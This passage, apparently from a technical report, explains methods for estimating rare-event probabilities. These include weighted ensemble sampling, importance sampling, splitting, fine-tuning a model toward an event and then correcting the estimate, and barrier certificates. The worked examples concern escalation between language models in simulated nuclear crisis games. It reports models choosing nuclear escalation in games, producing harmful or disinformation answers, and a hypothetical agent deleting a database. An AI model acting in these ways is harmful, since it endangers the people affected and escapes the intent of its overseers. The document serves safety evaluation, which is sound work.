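3. Sort the partial texts into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in the event.
4. Decide how many texts each group will have from now on, with at least one for every occupied group and N in total. Liu and colleagues give all the groups about the same number.
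5. Within each group, draw that many texts at random, with replacement and with chances proportional to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the texts drawn.
6. Return to step 2 until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event happened.

In small groups, the method makes several copies of a text and gives each a fraction of the original weight. In large groups, it merges texts by removing some and adding their weight to those that remain.

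An invented example shows the effect on precision. Suppose 10% of crisis games are tense at half-time, a tense game has a 1% chance of ending in strategic war, and a calm one has none. P is then 1 in 1,000. Out of 1,000 ordinary games, about 100 are tense and about one ends in war, so the relative error is about 100%. Now suppose the analyst groups the games by tension at half-time and resamples each group to 500 games. The 100 tense games are copied to make 500, each with a weight of 0.0002 instead of 0.001. About five of them end in war, and the relative error falls to 46%. Naive Monte Carlo would need nearly five times as many games to reach the same precision.

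The estimate is unbiased however the analyst groups the texts, even if the groups differ from one checkpoint to the next. As in multilevel splitting, this is because the redistribution doesn't change any text's expected weight. If a text has weight w, and its group has total weight W and is due to have n texts, the draw picks that text nw/W times on average. Each copy gets a weight of W/n, so the copies have a combined weight of w on average.

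A poor grouping still reduces precision. Suppose the analyst in the example groups the games by an irrelevant feature, such as whether the first message contains a particular word, and the two groups hold 10% and 90% of the games. Half the places then go to a tenth of the games, and the relative error rises to 128%, higher than with no grouping.

On the ladder, grouping exchanges by rung works perfectly because the probability of each future course depends only on the current rung. With a checkpoint after every move, simulating about 5,500 exchanges for up to 100 moves each would give a relative error of about 10%. That takes up to 550,000 moves, slightly fewer than multilevel splitting needs with a level at every rung.

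### One set of samples, several events

The complete texts and their weights represent everything the original model might write, including texts in which the event doesn't happen. If the definition of the event later changes, the analyst can get another unbiased estimate from the same texts by adding up the weights of those that meet the new definition. This is useful for escalation, where it is often best to report estimates for several thresholds.

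Importance sampling can fail here when the definition of the event changes, because its proposal distribution is suited to one event. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small language model that writes children's stories. They first sampled for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 without drawing new samples. A million direct samples gave a probability of 28.9 in 100,000 for the lower threshold. Two proposal-based methods gave less than half that, at 11.3 and 12.1 in 100,000, while four versions of weighted ensemble sampling gave between 28.5 and 33.0 in 100,000.

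The estimate for a new event can still be imprecise. For instance, if the groups separated games by nuclear threats, merging may have removed most of the games with cyber-attacks on early-warning systems. A few remaining games with large weights would then determine the estimate for those attacks.

### How much it gains

The gain, meaning the factor by which the method reduces the number of samples needed compared with naive Monte Carlo, has been modest so far. In another test with the story model, the event had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, and each study used 14,336 samples. Liu and colleagues repeated the studies 40 times. They tried grouping unfinished stories by toxicity score, and also tried grouping them by the model's internal activations early on and by the score later.

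| Grouping | Average estimate and scatter, per 100,000 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal activations, then score (best version) | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Score throughout | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 0.18 |

The score did badly because it measures how toxic a story already is, and stories that turn toxic often start out looking harmless. The activations seem to contain earlier signs of where the text is heading. Even the best version's estimates scatter by more than the probability itself, so one study of this size provides little information about it. Liu and colleagues also report how far each method's estimate is from the million-sample reference, with differences as small as 1%, but that reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories and so is itself uncertain by about 28%.

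The rival methods did no better in this test. Their estimates scattered by 3.7 and 4.3 per 100,000, whereas naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples would scatter by 2.9.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to a request for disinformation with a probability of 2.6%. Weighted ensemble estimates from 1,024 samples scattered by 0.52 percentage points, and naive estimates would scatter by about 0.50. The method had little advantage over naive sampling at such a high probability, and for the same reason it would have little advantage in estimating tactical nuclear use in Payne's games.

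### Sampling from an altered model

Other teams change the model so that the event becomes common, then correct the estimate with likelihood ratios. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They repeatedly sample from the altered model and adjust it to increase an easier-to-measure proxy for the event. If the event is an agent gaining access to a database and deleting it, the proxy could be the probability that the agent writes the delete command. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the program strengthens this penalty when the likelihood ratios become too uneven.

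The reported gains are much larger than those of weighted ensemble sampling. In estimating the probability that particular tokens appear, where that probability was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, even counting the training. The error was still considerable, as 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth with 128 samples per estimate.

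Those events were simple enough that their probabilities were known independently, and the models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A strategic nuclear war at the end of a long game is much harder to describe with a stand-in. Yang and colleagues also warn that the training, like the cross-entropy method, can concentrate on the easiest routes to the event and neglect others. Altering one side of the ladder saved little, so in a two-sided game the analyst would probably have to alter both models, which is impossible if one of them is closed.

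Dorman and colleagues avoid multiplying thousands of likelihood ratios. They start from a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the original model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual scores. They repeat this with rules that favour such scores more or less strongly, then combine all the samples. The token probabilities cancel out of the final weights, which depend only on the score and on a few constants estimated from the samples. They tested the method on an even smaller story model, asking how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues report that the method found no examples of their events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, because small changes to a text rarely reach an isolated kind of failure.

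### Models open only through an interface

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers. It randomizes the prompt by using 200 random numbers to determine its 40 tokens, and small changes to the numbers give related prompts. The method then keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations of them whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats, much like multilevel splitting.

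The estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of ordinary queries would have produced about one such answer. Eshra and colleagues found that the method agreed closely with naive Monte Carlo in four cases, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much smaller probabilities. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer. The researchers ensured this for the open models, but the two closed models sampled their words at random.

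These probabilities hold only for the chosen collection of prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For a crisis game, the analyst would have to replace the random token strings with briefings that a government might write, and specify how likely each one is. The result would measure how often escalation occurs across those briefings, whereas weighted ensemble sampling measures how often it occurs with a single fixed briefing.

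### A proposal for two-model crisis games

Weighted ensemble sampling could be extended to a game between two language models, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on single models answering single prompts.

The natural checkpoint is the end of a turn. Both models have finished writing by then, so even a closed model can continue from a copy of the saved state, whereas many interfaces don't allow a restart in the middle of an answer. In Payne's game, the saved state would consist of both sides' records of earlier turns, the territorial balance, the remaining forces and the turn number. If a provider stores hidden reasoning between requests, the analyst has to turn that storage off, or the copies won't match the original state.

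The groups should reflect how many turns remain and which side is losing, as well as the latest action. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose 175 on turn 17, 80 on turn 18 and 725 on turn 19, which an accident raised to 1,000. Grouping by the latest action alone would have put that game among those with little escalation a turn before the end. But adding features quickly increases the number of groups. Four levels of escalation, three stages of the game and three territorial positions make 36 possible groups, which could leave only five or six of 200 games in each. Finished games can form their own group, which keeps its weight and needs no more computation.

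Because the accident rule's probabilities are known, the program can calculate the effect of accidents instead of sampling them. After a choice of 950, any accident leads to 1,000. If the game has weight w and the accident probability is 10%, the program can add 0.1w to the estimate and continue the game without the accident at weight 0.9w. Keeping the accident total separate from the total for deliberate choices of 1,000 gives estimates of both accidental and deliberate escalation from the same games.

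The counterfactual test in the definition of a spiral replays a run with one side passive and all other random numbers the same. This test needs to change for language models, because the analyst may not be able to fix a closed model's random numbers, and the model's output would change anyway once the opponent behaved differently. The analyst could instead replay each escalated game many times against a passive opponent and report how often it still crosses the threshold.

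At Payne's average of about 2,400 words a turn, 200 games of 20 turns would take some 9.5 million words, the same as 255 ordinary games. If an event happens in one game in 1,000, those 255 games would probably not produce it. Whether the weighted version does better depends on the grouping, so it makes sense to play a few dozen ordinary games first. Strategic threats are common enough to study directly, so the analyst can check which features of a half-finished game best predict one and base the groups on those features.

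## Finding out whether an estimate is wrong

An analyst usually calculates the standard error of a rare-event estimate from the same runs as the estimate. If those runs miss the main route to a spiral, the estimate will be far too low, but the standard error may still be small. To find the mistake, the analyst needs information from outside those runs, such as a list of possible faults or an event whose probability is already known.

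### A shared fault on the ladder

Suppose that the shared fault on the ladder is 100 times as common as in the earlier examples, so that one encounter in 10,000 begins with a sensor fault that raises the probability of every upward move by either side from 0.3 to 0.6. The loop gain is then above 1. The gambler's ruin formula, now with r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, gives the probability that a faulty encounter becomes a spiral:

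(1 − r)/(1 − r²⁰) ≈ 0.333.

Combining both kinds of encounter gives

P = 0.0001 × 0.333 + 0.9999 × 5.83 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3.34 × 10⁻⁵,

or one encounter in 30,000. That is about 570 times the figure without the fault, and faulty encounters account for 99.8% of it.

Suppose an analyst raises each upward probability that was 0.3 to 0.7, changes nothing else in the simulation and makes 1,000 runs. There is a 90% chance that no run contains the fault. In that case, about 571 runs reach rung 20, all with the same weight, and the analyst reports 5.83 in 100 million with a relative error of 3%. The true value is about 20,000 reported standard errors from this estimate.

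Drawing a fault doesn't help much. Two-thirds of faulty runs die out and leave the estimate unchanged. In about 3% of studies, a faulty run reaches the top. The analyst altered nothing in that run, so it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 30 times too high. Almost no single study comes close to the true probability, even though the average over all studies is exactly right.

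Splitting fails in the same way. With 1,000 starts and a level at every rung, there is again a 90% chance that no start has the fault. Copies inherit their parent's starting conditions, so none can acquire the fault later. The analyst then gets an estimate of about 5.83 in 100 million, with a relative error of 16%. In roughly one study in 20, a faulty start survives the early levels. Its copies reach higher levels so much more often than the others that they soon make up nearly the whole population. The estimate in these studies averages about 6 in 10,000, which is nearly 20 times too high.

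Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain this kind of failure by showing that a poor proposal with too few runs in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the intended one, in this case a spiral without a fault. They also show that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. Their proofs concern sums of many random steps, but the same rule gives a sensible answer for the faulty ladder. D is about 10.3, so the analyst needs about 29,000 runs, which would produce on average three faults and one faulty spiral. But nobody can calculate D without already knowing what the spirals look like, an objection that *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) raises against all such formulas.

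### Separate estimates with and without the fault

The remedy, as with the rarer fault, is to force the fault in some runs and exclude it from the others. The analyst then combines the two estimates using the fault's known probability f:

P = f × P(spiral, given fault) + (1 − f) × P(spiral, given no fault).

With 800 faulty runs at the original probabilities and 200 normal runs at the swapped ones, the estimate is 3.34 in 100,000 with a relative error of 5%. The study that was wrong by a factor of 570 also used 1,000 runs. The analyst now has to supply f, and any error in f carries over to P, however many runs the analyst makes. If maintenance records understate the fault's frequency by a factor of three, the estimate will be too low by almost the same factor.

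Only faults above a certain probability need this treatment, because a fault with probability f can add at most f to P, even if it always causes a spiral. On the ladder, a fault can double the risk only if its probability is at least about 1 in 17 million. Many real faults are far more common than that, so the list may be long. Ten possible faults have 1,024 combinations, but the analyst can usually simulate only the 56 with at most two faults. If the faults are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that three or more occur together is about 1.2 in 10 billion, so the omitted cases can't add more than that to P.

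The bound doesn't help with a fault that nobody has listed, which is why the analyst also needs the checks described below.

### Drones and air taxis south of Paris

In *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues applied this separation to civilian drones. They simulated air taxis, surveillance drones and through traffic in an area of 24 by 16 kilometres. Each aircraft had a remote pilot and a system that detected nearby traffic and advised the pilot how to avoid it. Only the pilot could act on the advice. In one air-taxi scenario, the system reduced the probability of coming within 50 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically of another aircraft from 6.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 flights.

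One study of air taxis used multilevel splitting with distance as the score. For taxis that all flew at the same height, the simulation started with 5,000 runs containing about 360,000 flights. The first three levels were horizontal separations of 100, 50 and 25 metres, each with a vertical limit, and the last was a collision. The estimated probability per flight fell from about 1 in 100 at the first level to about 1 in 10,000 for a collision.

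Stroeve and colleagues distinguished local failures, which affect one aircraft's equipment, from regional failures, which affect every aircraft in the region, such as the loss of the ground network that carries the pilots' commands. Local failures occurred at random within the simulation runs. For a rare regional failure, they ran one set of simulations in which the system always worked and another in which it failed at a random moment and later recovered. They multiplied the risk in each case by that case's probability and added the results.

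*D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) gives the full results. The team combined two regional failures, a lost command link and less accurate satellite navigation, which gave four cases. Each case had 1,000 starts and about 36,000 flights by drones travelling between two airports. The probability of a close encounter barely differed between the cases, although it was somewhat higher when both failures occurred and the avoidance system was on. Almost all of the total came from the case with no regional failure.

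This is the opposite of the result for the faulty ladder, and of the earlier study of free flight, in which 98.4% of the risk came from encounters with a failed communication system. Stroeve and colleagues attribute the difference to a high risk under normal conditions. The simulation didn't coordinate arrivals and departures, so drones often met near the airports even when everything worked. They add that regional failures might matter more if the normal risk were lower. The bound above supports this, since a rare failure can't add much to a risk that is already far larger than the failure's own probability. For automated forces that rarely escalate under normal conditions, the faulty ladder is probably the better guide.

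The separate runs revealed no hidden danger, but they were worth making because the team couldn't have known that without simulating the failures. They also took a lot of computing time, because switching on the avoidance system made the simulation 60 to 250 times slower and each added failure condition doubles the number of cases. The figures are illustrative, as the team stresses, because they depend on more than 200 adjustable parameters and on what the team left out, such as coordinating flight plans in advance to avoid conflicts.

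### Looking at the weights

The usual first check on importance sampling is the effective sample size. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) defines it as

ESS = 1/(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²),

where vᵢ is the weight of run i divided by the sum of all the weights. It equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single run has all the weight. To check an estimate of P, the analyst should include only the spirals. On the ladder with swapped probabilities, the effective sample size of all 1,000 runs is about 429, but that is just the number of runs that fell to rung 0, whose weights are millions of times larger.

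A low effective sample size is a reliable warning. When the analyst alters only side A's moves, 10,000 runs contain about 300 spirals, but their effective sample size is typically about 3 or 4. A high value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. On the faulty ladder, all the sampled spirals have equal weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the formula for effective sample size only approximates a more reasonable measure that is too hard to compute.

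The share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight is easier to interpret. With one-sided sampling, a single run often supplies nearly half the total. The analyst should then examine the runs with the largest weights. In this case they are spirals in which side B did an unusually large part of the climbing, which suggests altering B's moves too. On the faulty ladder the largest share is under 0.2%, so this check does not reveal the fault.

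It also helps to recalculate the variance of the weights as the runs accumulate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that when the true variance is infinite, the sample variance is finite but grows greatly with the number of draws, and the estimates can jump even after 100,000 draws. A variance that keeps growing is therefore a bad sign, though a stable one doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. Stopping as soon as the estimated error is small enough is particularly risky. *The sample size required in importance sampling* proves that the estimated error will probably meet the chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is.

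### Repeating the study

Repeating the whole study independently gives an estimate of the error that doesn't rely on a formula. If the estimates from ten repetitions vary much more than their standard errors imply, the standard errors are too small. Repetition is especially useful for splitting, because runs that share ancestors aren't independent. With the cross-entropy method, the analyst should repeat the learning as well as the final batch, because a single-peaked proposal may settle on different routes in different repetitions.

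Repeating a study can easily fail to reveal a rare fault. Ten importance-sampling studies of the faulty ladder, with 1,000 runs each, have about a 72% chance of containing no faulty spiral, and they then all give about the same wrong answer. Out of 30 such studies, on average 29 give about 5.83 in 100 million and one gives about 1 in 1,000. The mean of those 30 results is 3.3 in 100,000, which is correct. Discarding the one high result as an outlier, or reporting the median, removes the only evidence of the fault.

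Experiments with language models show that close agreement can be misleading. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests ways of estimating how often a small model ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random input. Parulekar and Liu could check the estimates because Wu and Hilton had already run each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Their own method applies splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its text.

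They repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same target typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, but the errors varied between targets by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Differences between repetitions accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. An analyst who judged the method by its repeatability would therefore have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

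### Counting ancestors and comparing methods

In splitting, the analyst should record which original start each final run descends from and count the distinct starts. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that repeated copying reduces diversity, so the estimate may vary widely or the study may find no accidents. The count can also be used to detect overestimates on the faulty ladder, because nearly every spiral then descends from a single start. It can't be used to detect the more common underestimates, because about 40 starts then have descendants at the top, though none has the fault. The analyst should therefore also compare the ancestors' starting conditions with the list of possible faults. If no ancestor had a particular fault, the study provides no evidence about what that fault would do.

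Agreement between two methods is convincing only if they could have failed in different ways. Importance sampling and splitting agree on the faulty ladder in more than nine out of ten pairs of studies, but both are wrong by a factor of 570 because they draw the fault at its original frequency. Comparing them with a method that also alters the starting conditions would be a stronger test. Disagreement is more informative, as in the smallpox model, where the cross-entropy estimate was well below the estimates from splitting and naive Monte Carlo.

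### Checking against ordinary runs

Naive Monte Carlo draws every fault at its true frequency, including those nobody has thought of. It is too slow to estimate P directly, but the analyst can compare it with the rare-event method at lower thresholds. The table shows what this comparison would reveal on the faulty ladder if the analyst had missed the fault:

| Threshold | Estimate that misses the fault | True probability | True probability ÷ estimate |
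| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rung 5 | 1.96 in 100 | 1.96 in 100 | 1.002 |
| Rung 10 | 2.8 in 10,000 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 1.12 |
| Rung 15 | 4.0 in a million | 37 in a million | 9.3 |
| Rung 20 | 5.83 in 100 million | 3.34 in 100,000 | 570 |

Agreement at rung 5 is almost no evidence that the estimate is right at rung 20, because ordinary excursions are so common at rung 5 that they hide the fault. At rung 10, the analyst would need about two million runs to detect the difference reliably. The comparison is more powerful close to the real threshold, even though ordinary runs can't confirm a very small probability there. If the estimate of 5.83 in 100 million were right, 100,000 ordinary runs would have only a 0.6% chance of producing a spiral. With the fault, they produce about three on average, and at least one in 96% of studies. A single spiral is therefore a strong reason to doubt the estimate,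 and the analyst should be able to find the cause in its log.

The shape of the curve is another clue. Between rungs 15 and 20, the probability falls by a factor of about 69 without the fault but by only 11% with it. Such flattening suggests a second route to a spiral that, once begun, is hard to stop.

The analyst can also make the event more likely by changing the scenario, for example by placing the forces closer together, but the controllers may then behave differently. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that most of the eight open autopilots they tested violated the common assumption that an autopilot which passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones. A missile controller could likewise switch to a different rule at short range, so agreement there wouldn't validate the estimate at long range. Lowering the threshold is safer because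 it leaves the simulated encounters unchanged.

### Planting events of known probability

A more direct test is to add a spiral of known probability to the simulation and see whether the method finds it. A colleague of the analyst could add a hidden condition that occurs in one encounter in 100,000 and always causes a spiral, which should raise the estimate by almost exactly 1 in 100,000. An importance sampler that alters only the ladder's moves has a 99% chance of missing the condition in 1,000 runs, so this test would expose the weakness before anyone knew about the real sensor fault.

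Planting more varied events makes the test better, though real faults may still resemble none of them. Splitting will easily find a condition that raises the score gradually, but may miss one that takes effect all at once. The colleague should plant some events at the start of a run and others partway through, and include some that require several unlikely readings in a row.

Parulekar and Liu's benchmark offers a similar test, since its answers are already approximately known. They chose the main settings of their method using events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which naive Monte Carlo can check, then tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. They also left four of the eight input types unused during development. An analyst studying escalation could take both precautions. The benchmark itself is uncertain for the rarest events, because 4.3 billion samples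 contain only about four occurrences, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%.

The benchmark also helped identify the cause of the worst errors. The method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, and on the hardest type of input some estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The standard checks on the sampler found no problem, but the fitted distribution had the wrong shape. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 targets tested had errors that large. With a distribution that allows more extreme values, only one did, and none did when the extremes could occur together instead of independently. That last improvement is weak evidence because it concerns a single target, but the mechanism is the same as in the shared fault, where treating each side's errors as independent would hide most of the risk.

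Checks on the sampling cannot correct an assumption of this kind. In one of Romani de Oliveira and Musiak's examples, an aircraft with a faulty altimeter flies between two mountains, and their calculation converges on a collision probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The result is so small mostly because altitude errors are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 feet, while a collision requires an error of roughly 1,400 feet.

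### Scoring the estimators

Once the true probabilities are known, the analyst needs a way to score the estimates. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because the most common events dominate it. Squaring the error of the logarithm treats all probabilities alike, but the score is infinite when a method returns zero, as several methods often do. Parulekar and Liu instead propose the penalty

B = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

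where q is the true probability and p the estimate. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. They then divide by q^(2−α), so that being wrong by a given factor costs about the same at any level of rarity. The setting α determines the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor cost the same, and at higher values underestimates cost more. For any α, an analyst minimises the expected penalty by reporting an honest best estimate.

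The choice of α changed which method came out ahead. The table compares their splitting method with an older one that recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent and tends to overestimate. Lower penalties are better:

| Language model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombination, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
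| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain because splitting no longer beat the older method in every model when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference values. All the models were tiny and the events were single tokens, so neither ranking is likely to hold for escalation.

The scoring rule itself does carry over. Applied to the faulty ladder, with ε small enough to ignore, it gives these penalties:

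| Reported probability | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.83 in 100 million | 44 | 566 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 (a spiral is certain) | 342 | 9.3 |

An unbiased importance sampler produces the first result in about 97% of studies, so it scores badly under either setting. A method that the analyst will run only once should therefore not be recommended just because it is unbiased.

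A score that penalizes underestimates heavily can favor a useless method. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, but even at α = 2, an analyst who declares a spiral certain scores far better than one who reports the precise-looking low figure. At α = 3, the penalty for declaring certainty never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for underestimating by a factor of two. It is better to choose between methods with the symmetric penalty and add any safety margin afterwards as a separate, visible step.

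## Putting an upper bound on the probability and reporting it

An upper bound is one way to add a safety margin openly. It is a number that P should not exceed, reported with the reason for thinking so. The reason can be a count of runs, a proof from the model's rules, or an allowance for conditions that the model leaves out. Each guards against a different mistake, so an analyst will usually need more than one.

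### What a clean set of runs shows

If a run ends in a spiral with probability P, the chance that n independent naive runs contain no spiral is (1 − P)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n runs produce no spiral, the 95% upper limit on P is 3/n, because if P were any higher, fewer than one study in 20 would end without one. A million runs of the ladder without a spiral therefore show only that P is below 3 in a million, about 50 times the true value. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million runs without a spiral, and there is an 83% chance that so many runs would include at least one. The limit rises to 4.7/n after one spiral, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

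The limit assumes that the analyst fixed the controllers and the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team keeps testing new versions of its software until one completes a million runs without a spiral. If every version has a true P of 3 in a million, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. The team should therefore report how many versions it tried, or test the final one again with new runs.

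### Why weighted runs need a different limit

The 3/n rule treats every run as a 0 or a 1. In importance sampling a spiral counts as its weight, so the rule doesn't apply. An analyst who uses it anyway gets a limit on how often the altered simulation produces spirals. With the ladder's probabilities swapped, about 571 runs in 1,000 reach rung 20, and the corresponding limit is 60%. Every spiral on the ladder has the same weight, (3/7)¹⁹, so multiplying the 60% limit by that weight gives a valid upper limit for P of 6.1 in 100 million. This doesn't work when the weights differ.

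The usual fallback is to add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. This works only if the sample contains the runs that contribute most to the probability, which it usually doesn't when the analyst alters only side A's moves.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a limit in April that holds for any number of weighted runs, however unevenly the weights are spread. Let Z be the importance-sampling estimate from N independent runs, V the sample variance of the runs' scores, and W a cap that no score can exceed. Then, with confidence 1 − β,

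P ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The middle term accounts for the scatter visible in the sample, and the last term allows for large weights the sample may have missed. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.6W/N.

The upper bound depends heavily on the cap on the weights, which Dietrich and colleagues get from a defensive mixture. This cap is always above 1, so the last term of the bound is larger than 8.6/N, which is nearly three times the limit from N naive runs with no spiral. On the ladder, the analyst would need about 150 million runs just to bring this term down to the size of P.

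A much smaller cap is available on the ladder because only spirals score above zero, and each scores (3/7)¹⁹ when the probabilities are swapped. A thousand runs then give an upper limit of about 6.3 in 100 million, close to the true 5.83. But this cap is wrong if one encounter in 10,000 has the shared sensor fault and the analyst has not altered the fault's probability, because a faulty run that reaches the top then has a weight of 1. With the same thousand runs, the correct cap gives an upper limit on P of only about 9 in 1,000, while the wrong cap gives a limit more than 500 times lower than the true probability. The largest weight in the sample can't replace a proven cap, because the runs with larger weights may be missing from the sample.

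Dietrich and colleagues tested their upper limit on two problems in which a simplified model had marked a set of starting conditions as safe. In the first, a car follows another and has to brake. The safe set assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3, and 0.845% of the starting conditions led to a collision. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between the weighted limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary limit. In the second, a small four-rotor aircraft had to stay within a range of heights, and the true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million runs and a confidence level of 99.9999%, the upper limit was 1.38% with weighting and 1.43% without.

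These are good results for failures that happen about once in 100 attempts. They don't show that the method gives useful upper bounds for events as rare as one in a million, where n ordinary runs usually produce no failures and give a bound of 3/n, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The formula also requires independent runs, so it can't be applied to the copies in a splitting study. A much simpler argument works for splitting, but it gives a lower limit on P. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times P in at most 5% of studies, because otherwise its average would be above P. So P is at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence. If one splitting study gives an estimate of 1 in a million, a supplier who claims that P is below 5 in 100 million should explain the difference.

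### A bound that needs no runs

A supermartingale is a quantity that changes at random but does not rise on average. Whatever has happened so far, its expected value after the next move is no higher than its value now. On the ladder, (7/3)^rung is a supermartingale. From rung i it moves to (7/3)^(i+1) with probability 0.3 and to (7/3)^(i−1) with probability 0.7, so its expected next value is

(7/3)^i × (0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = (7/3)^i × (0.7 + 0.3) = (7/3)^i.

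The average stays exactly level. If the chance of moving up is less than 0.3, it falls.

The exchange starts on rung 1, where the quantity is 7/3, so its average when the run ends can't be more than 7/3. In every run that reaches rung 20 it equals (7/3)²⁰, and it is never negative in the others. The spirals alone therefore contribute P × (7/3)²⁰ to the average, which means that

P × (7/3)²⁰ ≤ 7/3, or P ≤ (3/7)¹⁹ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁷.

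The true probability is 5.83 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is less than twice the true value. The bound is higher because (7/3)^rung is still 1 in runs that end at rung 0. Using (7/3)^rung − 1 instead, which is 0 there, gives the exact probability.

This proof assumes only that neither side ever escalates with probability above 0.3, given everything that has happened up to that point. Within that limit, the bound holds whatever strategy B uses, even if B stores every earlier move, learns during the exchange or has access to A's source code. Runs against a single opponent policy could not establish this, however many there were. The limit must hold in every situation, not just on average. In an encounter with the shared fault, both sides escalate with probability 0.6, so the proof no longer applies.

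The bound also disappears if B has no ceiling. Suppose A still escalates with probability 0.3 and B always escalates. B undoes each of A's downward moves, so the exchange never returns to rung 0. It climbs two rungs whenever A escalates, so it reaches rung 20 with probability 1, after 61 moves on average. For this version of A, a useful bound therefore requires some assumption about B.

The next table gives the highest possible P for each ceiling on B's chance of escalating, with A's chance never above 0.3:

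| Ceiling on B's chance of escalating | Highest possible P |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5.83 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| No ceiling | 100% |

At 0.7, B's tendency to escalate exactly offsets A's tendency to back down. Below that point, the probability of a spiral falls exponentially as the ladder gets longer, so a modest assumption about B gives a strong bound. Above it, adding rungs hardly lowers the probability.

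A can also get a bound by changing its own design. Against an opponent that always escalates, A must make nine upward moves for the exchange to reach the top, rung 20. If A's software can make at most eight in one encounter, and must then back down until a person intervenes, no opponent can drive the exchange to the top. This is a stronger guarantee than any probability, and it requires no intelligence about B's software. But it relies on the ladder's rule that A can always bring the exchange down a rung, which a determined attacker might prevent.

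### Finding such proofs for larger systems

For larger systems, engineers search for the supermartingale by computer. They look for a function of the system's state that does not rise on average, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and is as low as possible at the start. The function's starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of ever becoming unsafe. On the ladder, the function (3/7)^(20 − rung) meets these conditions and gives the bound above. Some versions let the function rise by a small amount at each step, which adds that amount times the number of steps to the bound.

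Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares the software available for this and related tasks. One tool, PRoTECT, handles systems whose behaviour follows polynomial equations, and searches for a certificate that is also a polynomial. It proves that certain expressions are never negative by writing them as sums of squares, since a square can't be negative.

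Other tools divide the possible states into small cells. They calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to every other, then find the worst case within those bounds. One of them, IMPaCT, also accepts disturbances known only to lie within limits, which an analyst might use to represent a constrained opponent.

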